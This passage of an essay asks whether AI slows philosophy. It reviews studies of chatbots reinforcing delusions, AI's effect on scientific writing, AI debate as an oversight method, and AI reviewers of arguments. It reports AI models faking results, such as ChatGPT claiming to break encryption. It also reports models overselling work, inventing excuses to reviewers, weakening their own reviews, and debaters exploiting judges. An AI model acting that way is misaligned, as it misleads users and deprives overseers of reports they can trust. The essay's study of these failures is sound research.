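| Source | Whom it covers | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | 215,712 mental health patients at one US centre | Diagnosed psychosis that chatbot use seemed to worsen (28) | 0.013% |
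| Aarhus University | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region | Any possible harm from chatbots (38) | 0.07% |
| Aarhus University | The same patients | Worsened delusions (11) | 0.02% |
| OpenAI | About 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | 0.07% |

The two figures of 0.07% measure different things in different populations, so their match is a coincidence. The hospital studies miss people who never sought treatment and people whose doctors did not ask about chatbots or did not record the answer. OpenAI's estimate, by contrast, includes people who would have been ill without ChatGPT. Outsiders cannot check that estimate, and Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that AI companies tend to publish findings that reflect well on them.

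None of these figures measures false belief among healthy users. A philosopher who becomes 95% sure of a weak argument would not go to hospital or show signs of mania as a result. Even Brooks might not have been included in the Vanderbilt count, because his therapist did not think he was psychotic.

Delusions at these rates could not slow a field by themselves. In a field of 10,000 people, 0.07% is seven people, and their colleagues would probably notice that something was wrong. If AI slows philosophy by making people overconfident, the effect must be milder and reach far more of them. The clinical figures don't measure how common that milder effect is.

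### Whether better models prevent it

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models respond to a user with delusions. One of the researchers played Lee, a depressed, withdrawn man who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation. By the end of Lee's 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5, the chatbot was claiming to be conscious and helping him record evidence for his theory.

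The researchers gave each model either none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, in a form that made the chatbot's replies look like the model's own. They then added a new message from Lee, such as one asking for experiments to test the simulation or one in which he considered hiding his beliefs from his psychiatrist. Human raters who did not know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and safe behaviour, such as challenging it or suggesting outside help.

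| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The earlier conversation made GPT-4o much worse, raising its risk score from 0.77 to 2.12, but it made Claude and GPT-5.2 safer. Both often used what Lee had said earlier as a reason for concern about him. Nicholls and colleagues conclude that companies can prevent chatbots from reinforcing delusions. The release dates support this conclusion. Grok, Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.2 came out within a month of one another in late 2025, so the differences between them must come more from how the companies trained them than from general progress in AI.

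The study is limited because the researchers collected only one reply to most messages and Lee was not a real patient. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also criticises the study's small number of models and loosely controlled script.

The safer models seem to have responded to signs of illness, which is a more important limit for philosophy. When GPT-5.2 was given a message from Lee without the earlier conversation, it sometimes treated his delusion as philosophical inquiry or metaphor. Claude was also less consistent when a message used philosophical terms. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusional language grew much less when a chatbot adjusted its replies to a running score of such language in the user's messages. This safeguard would not help a healthy person with a bad argument about personal identity, because their score would be low.

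When Lee concluded that he and the AI were the only conscious minds, Gemini disagreed, but explained that the simulation was not running other people at full consciousness. It objected to one conclusion while accepting the theory and adding to it. A philosopher who asks a model for objections could likewise have a lively debate about the details of a theory whose first premise is wrong. However, when the researchers told Gemini that the exchange was a test, it acknowledged that it had reinforced Lee's delusions.

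Later work suggests that newer models have improved less evenly than the scores above imply. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested various models by having them write the next reply in 589 excerpts from the conversations of 18 people who had reported harm. Every model behaved better than the chatbots in the original conversations, even GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies and did much better the second time. Because the excerpts came from conversations chosen for having gone badly, some improvement was likely whichever model was tested. The original chatbots may also have had access to memories of earlier conversations, which the test left out.

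Newer and larger models were not consistently better. GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour when it saw more of the conversation, the opposite of what happened with GPT-5.2 and Lee. Even the longest excerpts had only 20 messages, while Brooks and ChatGPT exchanged thousands.

### From delusions to weak arguments

Brooks's experience resembles ordinary research that goes wrong in several ways. He had an idea that excited him, a chatbot told him it was important, and for three weeks nobody who understood the subject examined it. People can go through a mild version of this without being ill. Nicholls and colleagues cite descriptions of users who become preoccupied with ideas they developed with a chatbot and feel they have discovered something. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes placing such effects on one spectrum with outright psychosis.

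If there is such a spectrum, philosophers may be in a worse position than Brooks, whose theory made a checkable claim about encryption. They may never realize they are wrong, whereas Brooks did when he read Gemini's reply. People who never discover their mistake do not join support groups or send their chat logs to researchers, so no study of self-reported harm will find them.

There are also good reasons to doubt the comparison. Many of the people in the clinical studies were vulnerable before they used a chatbot. At Vanderbilt, 25 of the 28 patients had a history of psychiatric medication. Olisaeloka and colleagues add that heavy chatbot use may be an effect of the early stages of an illness rather than its cause. Brooks had no psychiatric history, but he was sleeping little, skipping meals and using more cannabis as the weeks went on.

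The best-known cases also involved models that few people use now. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats in the study of 19 users, although the researchers could not identify the model for nine of them. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026 and says it has improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. But results for newer models are uneven, so this objection is only partly convincing.

Another objection is that experts reject these theories at once. Tao quickly saw that something was wrong with Brooks's formulas, and a mathematics journal would have rejected them. Such theories waste readers' time, but they don't enter the literature, where others could build on them. To slow philosophy, weak arguments would have to convince experts, and Brooks's case is not evidence about arguments that do. It does show that people without expertise are a poor check. His best friend of 20 years told him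 that he might be onto something and was soon caught up in the story too.

How far the extreme cases apply to research also depends on why the models behaved as they did. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt connects "AI psychosis" with the overselling he saw in his own projects. In the more extreme version, someone believes they have achieved something significant when it is really "crankery". He thinks the two may partly share a cause in recent models, because a model that tries hard to make its output look good would produce both. But he guesses that many cases, especially with GPT-4o, came from models going along with the user's mood, rather like role-play, which he considers mostly unrelated to overselling.

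ChatGPT seems to have both faked results and played along with a dramatic story in its conversations with Brooks. It reported that its programs had broken encryption when they had not, much like what Greenblatt saw in programming tasks. The talk of surveillance by security agencies reads more like a model continuing a thriller. Toner calls chatbots "improv machines" because they add to whatever scene the conversation has set. Faked results are the greater danger to research, because a scholar can complete a whole project without giving the model a dramatic story to continue.

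Researchers could test whether delusions and overconfidence in weak arguments have the same cause by comparing models. If they do, models that handle users like Lee well should also be better at telling healthy users that their arguments fail. There is a hint that they may not be, because GPT-5.1, the version before GPT-5.2, left people overconfident on Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle. But nobody has given the same models both kinds of test.

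Chat logs from ordinary users would also help. Moore and colleagues have published the tool they used to label messages, and researchers could apply it to the chats of people who developed theories with a chatbot and reported no harm. If chatbots made claims of grand significance to these people as often as in the extreme cases, and they still judged their ideas sensibly, flattery alone would be a poor explanation of the extreme cases. If their confidence rose steadily with the amount of flattery, it would be much more plausible that ordinary users and the extreme cases lie on a single spectrum.

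An experiment could show cause and effect. Researchers could ask several hundred graduate students to develop a philosophical argument over three weeks, randomly assigning them to work with an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to criticise, or no AI. Philosophers would then assess the arguments without knowing which group each student was in, and each student would predict the verdict. The results would link the delusions to ordinary weak reasoning only if students with the ordinary chatbot overestimated their work more than the others did, and if their overestimates grew with the time they had spent talking to it.

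## Whether human and AI reviewers can keep weak arguments out

A field can keep making progress even if many philosophers find weak arguments convincing, as long as editors, referees and readers stop most of those arguments before other people build on them. The experts who ignored Brooks's theory of numbers spent almost no time on it, but a competent-looking paper takes much longer to reject. AI increases the number of such papers and can also help review them.

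### When good prose stops being a sign of good work

Good writing used to help editors decide which papers to send to referees. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied how AI has affected this signal. They collected 2.1 million preprints, papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. The papers came from arXiv (mathematics, physics, computer science and related fields), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). They estimated from the wording of the abstracts which authors had used AI.

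After adopting AI, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors who had not adopted it. If a journal received 50% more submissions and kept the same referees, they would have a third less time for each paper.

Some of this extra work probably deserved to be read. Output rose by 43% to 89%, depending on the repository, among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24% to 46% among researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This fits Demsas's hope that AI will stop people with good ideas from losing out because of their prose.

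Kusumegi and colleagues also scored how complex the writing was, based on the length of words and sentences. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no sign of AI use, but less likely to if they were AI-assisted. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

The reversal is good evidence that elaborate prose is no longer a reliable sign of quality, but it does not show that reviewers were fooled. If such prose had impressed them, the most elaborate AI-assisted papers should have done best. However, the study used reviewers' decisions as its measure of quality, so it could not have detected a weak paper that convinced them. It also cannot show that AI caused the rise in output, since researchers may turn to AI when they have a lot to write up.

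Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge papers by their prose may rely more on an author's reputation and university. That would undo much of AI's benefit to researchers outside famous departments.

Authors may also become worse at filtering their own ideas. Bietti and Bangerter (2026) argue in *Will the widespread use of large language models in scientific writing undermine scientists' critical thinking?* that writing is a form of thinking as well as a way to communicate. A philosopher who writes out an argument may discover that one step does not follow. If a model writes the paper instead, its wording may hide the gap before the philosopher notices it.

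So far, there is little sign of a general collapse in scientific writing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics and the health and life sciences. Some words that models favour, such as "underscore", became much more common after 2022, but most longer-term trends in vocabulary, structure and range of topics continued much as before. Topics in biomedical papers appeared to narrow, but this came largely from standard passages on matters such as licensing and authors' contributions.

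Bekkerman and colleagues found that the density of technical terms kept rising, and they conclude that AI has not diluted scientific writing. This is useful evidence against the more dramatic predictions, but it is little help in judging whether the papers' arguments are sound. A model can easily supply technical terms, so their density would also rise if weak papers had become better at looking scientific. The study did not cover philosophy.

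### Judging a paper by who wrote it

Busy editors and readers can save time by treating human authorship as a reason to read something. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends this in a post that Daily Nous discussed in 2026. He thinks philosophy journals should reject papers written by AI, although he does not object to every use of AI in writing. Readers have limited time and often cannot assess every detail of an argument, so evidence of its likely quality is useful. If a human expert chose the words, that is some evidence that the view is worth considering. On his account, this would hold even if an AI had produced exactly the same text.

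Readers do not know in advance which arguments are sound, so who wrote a paper can affect how much they should trust it, even though, as Schwitzgebel agrees, "a sound argument is a sound argument" whoever wrote it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of human-written papers and 5% of AI-written ones are sound, and that a reader accepts 80% of sound papers and 20% of weak ones. A human-written paper that this reader accepts has a 50% chance of being sound, compared with about 17% for an AI-written one.

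It would not matter who wrote an argument if readers could check it conclusively. One of the blog's readers asks whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, would be worth reading. If a computer has checked the proof, readers don't need to trust its author. The same reader also gives the example of a convincing AI solution to the problem of why conscious experience exists, but that solution could convince people and still be wrong.

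Another reader, Dale Miller, argues that authorship matters less once a good journal has published a paper, since publication is strong evidence that it is worth reading. This is partly right, but a paper accepted by two independent referees with the standards in the example has an 80% chance of being sound if a person wrote it and a 46% chance if an AI did. The gap closes only if referees are very good at detecting weak papers. Authors have also usually thought about their topic for longer than any referee, so their judgment is still some evidence of a paper's quality after publication.

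The discount also depends on Schwitzgebel's claim that human experts currently think better than AI, which some readers dispute. If the typical AI-written paper became sounder than the typical human-written one, then by the same reasoning editors should prefer AI-written papers.

Rules against AI-written work are also hard to enforce. The journal *Ethics* has announced an AI policy, but one study found that after major publishers adopted rules on AI assistance, only 76 of 75,000 papers disclosed it. Eli Alshanetsky points out that an editor can prove plagiarism by finding the source, but usually cannot prove that a model wrote a paper. Editors would have to rely on authors' honesty and their own sense of what sounds human. Alshanetsky fears that this would favour authors whom editors already trust and undermine anonymous review.

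An informal quiz suggests that people can be unreliable at recognizing AI-written text. Matthew Braham's colleagues correctly identified AI-written hotel reviews 53% to 66% of the time. Another reader scored 75% but objected that hotel reviews are short and formulaic, so long philosophical papers might be easier to identify. An editor who is right 75% of the time would still wrongly reject many human authors.

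Suspicion may also harm difficult human work. One Daily Nous reader used to assume that a hard passage would make sense with enough effort, but noticed that this assumption disappeared when the text came from Claude. Another now worries that a difficult text may be AI-generated nonsense. Some good philosophy is hard to read, and a field will miss more of it if people stop giving authors the benefit of the doubt.

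### Two models argue and a judge decides

AI could take over some of the reading. The best-studied proposal is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues put forward in 2018 as a way to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or weaker model decides which answer is right. The judge does not have to find the flaw in a bad argument, because pointing it out helps the opposing model win. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer. The experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which one adviser argued for an assigned answer, were close to consultancy.

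Early results on AI debate depended on what the judge could see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), models debated questions about a story that was hidden from the judge. Debate helped judges find the right answer, and it helped more when the researchers selected for persuasive debaters. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks. When the judge had all the relevant information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Part of debate's early success may therefore have come from debaters quoting passages the judge could not otherwise read. Debate may help less when a philosopher reviews a paper on free will, because the reviewer already has the whole argument.

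In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge who has access to all the information. One model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, and a copy of it criticised or endorsed that answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The judge's score was the average of its accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on incorrect ones. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy with three of the five pairs of models, and made no clear difference with the other two.

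Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic was present. When debate worked, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers, which is the error a field needs its reviewers to avoid.

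The critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so a single AI-written referee report might be almost as useful as a full debate. But five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and a journal would have trouble applying it, because its editors couldn't tell whether an AI critic judges philosophical arguments better than the referees do without knowing which arguments are sound.

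*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people and a range of models as judges of debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The copies argued for opposite answers to questions on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Each debate had three turns of up to 100 words, and judges answered the question before and after reading it. The researchers arranged for about half the human judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic.

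| Judge | Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | One adviser argues for one answer | 51% | 49% |
| Individual people | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B (a small, freely available model) | Debate | 72% | 48% |

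(The change for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant.)

This is encouraging for human reviewers, since debate corrected some people who started out wrong, while a single adviser did not help on average. But guessing would be right half the time, so 58% is not high for a filter. People who felt very sure after a debate were right more often. When Carro and colleagues pooled judgments from two of the human experiments, 75% of those made with at least 85% confidence were correct, but judgments that confident made up little more than a quarter of the total.

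People did well when they read the debate separately and then voted, and discussing it did not make them more accurate. Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 49% correct to 44% when they had to reach a consensus. In groups of seven copies, outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer 17% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 9% of the time.

Mixing different models reversed this pattern. Outnumbered judges switched to the majority view 11% of the time when they were right and 28% of the time when they were wrong. The researchers had told these AI judges beforehand what to believe about the general topic, so ordinary AI reviewers may not behave the same way. Still, a journal that wants several AI opinions on a paper would probably do better to ask different models separately than to ask several copies of one model to agree.

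### Debate without an answer key

All of these tests used questions with known answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used more publicly controversial questions, with two copies of GPT-4o arguing about disputed factual claims while people questioned them. The researchers gave the debaters relevant sources to cite, but if two models disagree about whether a person survives having their mind copied into a computer, neither can cite a source that settles it.

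*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions for which even the debaters had no access to a correct answer, so the researchers could measure which model persuaded the judge but not whether the judge had chosen correctly. Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. This would help philosophy if the models' beliefs about it tended to be true. But if training had given them all the same mistaken view of free will, their debates would tend to spread it.

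A debater can also win by making a flaw hard to locate, which researchers call the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose a model defends a false conclusion with 50 steps, each of which seems 98% likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%. An honest opponent may be fairly sure that something is wrong but unable to say which step it is, and the judge may then side with the model because it seems able to answer every objection. Theorists have designed forms of debate to reduce this risk. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues think the risk is at least as serious in philosophy as elsewhere (*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, 2025).

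Carro and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that a dishonest debater may be able to win by exploiting judges' systematic errors. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, the order of two moral cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, so a debater could gain an advantage by choosing which case to present first. An opponent could respond by presenting the cases in the opposite order, which a lone adviser would have no reason to do. Debate might therefore reduce this bias even where nobody can score the result.

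Training models through debate has so far had mixed effects. In one experiment that Carro and colleagues describe, a weaker model judged debates and the debaters learned from its decisions. The training made answers to mathematical problems more accurate, but it also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Researchers could see both changes by comparing the judge's decisions with the right answers, but in ethics, a debater that had learned to exploit the judge would look much like one that had learned to argue well.

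### AI reviewers and misleading write-ups

In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says it helps to have a second copy of a model review the first copy's work, which he does routinely. He reports that on fairly straightforward tasks, the reviewer gives a reasonable picture of the work if he tells it to be critical and to ignore existing descriptions. The first model often received feedback that it was greatly overselling its results.

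The reviewers were also surprisingly gullible. Some write-ups convinced them that a failed task had succeeded, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Their scores could be a poor guide to real progress, partly because attempts that cheated achieved less but looked better. When a reviewer noticed missing work, the first model often made up an excuse, such as a nonexistent time limit, and the reviewer often accepted it.

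How well the reviewers did depended heavily on their instructions. They missed more cheating when nobody told them what kind to look for. When the model that had done the work also set up the review, it sometimes gave instructions that made the review less critical. Greenblatt also found that asking a model to look for issues could lead it to assume there must be one. Once, a model repeatedly asked him where the issue was when none existed. According to Elasky and colleagues, earlier studies found that AI critics help people spot flaws in summaries and code but also report flaws that don't exist.

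These observations are informal, like the rest of Greenblatt's post, but gullible reviewers would be a bigger problem in philosophy than in programming. Someone reviewing a program can ignore the description and run the code, but a philosophical essay gives a reviewer nothing to inspect apart from the write-up.

An editor could strip away an essay's polish by having one model reduce it to numbered premises and a conclusion, then showing another model only that summary. But the summary can also lose a qualification that the argument needs, or fill a gap in it without indicating the change, so a human referee would still need to compare it with the essay. It should also help to ask reviewers to check whether any term changes its meaning or any premise assumes the conclusion. MacAskill caught both errors in AI-written work.

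An AI reviewer adds little if it falls for the same weak arguments as the human reviewer. In the earlier example where polish raised false acceptance to 50%, a human reader accepted 16 sound arguments and 40 weak ones. If an AI reviewer then approved 80% of each, about 13 sound arguments and 32 weak ones would remain. The field would lose three sound arguments, and only 29% of the accepted arguments would be sound, the same as before.

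### How well models rate philosophical criticism

Cooper and colleagues have collected expert ratings of arguments, which other reviewers' judgments can be compared with. They argue that philosophers can often agree on how good an argument is even when they disagree about the conclusion. For example, a utilitarian and a critic of utilitarianism might both accept that an objection is important and that nobody has fully answered it. The researchers gathered short texts defending positions in areas such as ethics, the philosophy of mind and AI safety, along with 951 critiques of them. People with expertise in these topics rated each critique from 0 to 1 overall and on six specific qualities, including whether its claims were correct and how successfully it attacked its target.

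In one text, a moral conclusion is supposed to follow from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised it as insightful. A better critique is that the second premise makes a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts scored this critique between 0.95 and 1.

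The model may have approved the bad critique because it resembles a standard and often correct reply to this type of argument. An AI referee that made this mistake would reject a paper for the wrong reason, or tell an author that an objection works when it doesn't.

Cooper and colleagues measured how often each model ranked two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, counting an error more heavily when the human scores were further apart. Random ratings produced an error of 0.173. GPT-4o scored 0.146, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.090 and GPT-5, the best model tested, scored 0.080. Random ratings should get about half of these weighted comparisons wrong, so a score of 0.080 means GPT-5 got a little under a quarter wrong.

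Newer and larger models generally did better, as the optimists would expect. But letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference and sometimes led to slightly worse results. The researchers' best guess is that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it does not carry over to other subjects. That supports Dai's worry about training on subjects with easy feedback, at least for the models of 2025.

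GPT-5 was still less reliable than the experts. On a broader measure that also uses the other ratings, three experts differed from the main rater by an average of 0.14 to 0.16, while GPT-5 differed from her by 0.20 to 0.21 on the same critiques. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports scores on a benchmark of this kind as the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The benchmark's creators put the highest achievable score at about 85, because the experts' ratings are not perfectly consistent.

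The experts' agreement matters because the ladder of graders that Bentham's Bulldog proposed depends on people who can recognise good reasoning without first agreeing on the conclusion. In one test, four to six experts separately rated up to 52 critiques and then discussed them in meetings for seven or eight hours. They were not supposed to change a rating just because others disagreed. Only three large disagreements remained afterwards. The experts largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was true.

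This is some of the best evidence that philosophers can judge arguments reliably, but it comes from a small group. One person rated nearly all the critiques, and Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have disagreed more. People who discuss arguments for hours may also persuade one another of the same mistake. When a critique relied on intuition, the experts tended to rate it according to their own intuitions, which were often linked to the conclusions they favoured.

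A model could also score well without understanding the arguments, by rewarding the researchers' writing style. Most of the critiques written by models were weak, while the long ones written by the researchers were nearly always strong. Such a model would repeat the old habit of judging work by its prose, and it would fail as soon as authors asked an AI to imitate the researchers' style.

### Proofs in moral philosophy

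Some philosophical arguments can avoid these problems because a computer can check the reasoning. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how a society should weigh its members' interests. It assumes that each person's preferences, and society's, follow certain rules of rational choice under risk, and that society should prefer one outcome to another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. It follows that society must value outcomes by a weighted sum of people's welfare. In 2000 Gustaf Arrhenius proved that, given a few conditions most people find reasonable, any theory of population ethics must accept at least one counterintuitive conclusion.

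Such a proof shows that we must accept the conclusion or reject a premise, but not which. It can therefore rule out positions that seemed consistent, which is the kind of negative progress Chalmers credits philosophers with. AI is already good at formal proof in mathematics, and elegant prose has no effect on whether a proof checker accepts a proof.

But a proof checker would also approve the argument about Aunt Dahlia, because its conclusion follows from its premises. The dispute is over whether the second premise is purely factual, which depends on what the words mean. The same difficulty arises whenever someone translates an idea such as fairness into symbols, because the checker can confirm what follows from the definition but not whether the definition captures what people mean by fairness.

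In a small informal trial, Claude wrote three proofs that certain moral principles cannot all be true. One extended Arrhenius's result in a fairly obvious way. In another, the result came entirely from a definition, and one of the two supposedly conflicting principles was irrelevant. The last was a special case of a theorem Amartya Sen proved in 1970. A critic found that the first proof introduced an assumption it never used, and that another included "e.g." in a premise that was supposed to be stated exactly.

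A proof checker would have forced Claude to replace the "e.g." with something precise. It would not have flagged the unused assumption, the definition that guaranteed the conclusion by itself, or the repetition of Sen's result, since none of these makes a proof invalid. Claude did notice the last two itself. The critic had also found models surprisingly bad at formal philosophy in general, including at working out what a view implies, although MacAskill had a much better experience with them in population ethics.

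Computer proof checkers can help with only a minority of philosophical work. By one rough guess, about a tenth of papers in analytic philosophy contain a proof. For those papers, a checker would let referees spend their time on the premises and definitions. But models could also produce valid proofs from doubtful premises far faster than referees could assess them. A reader who knows that a computer has verified every step may also question the premises less than they should.
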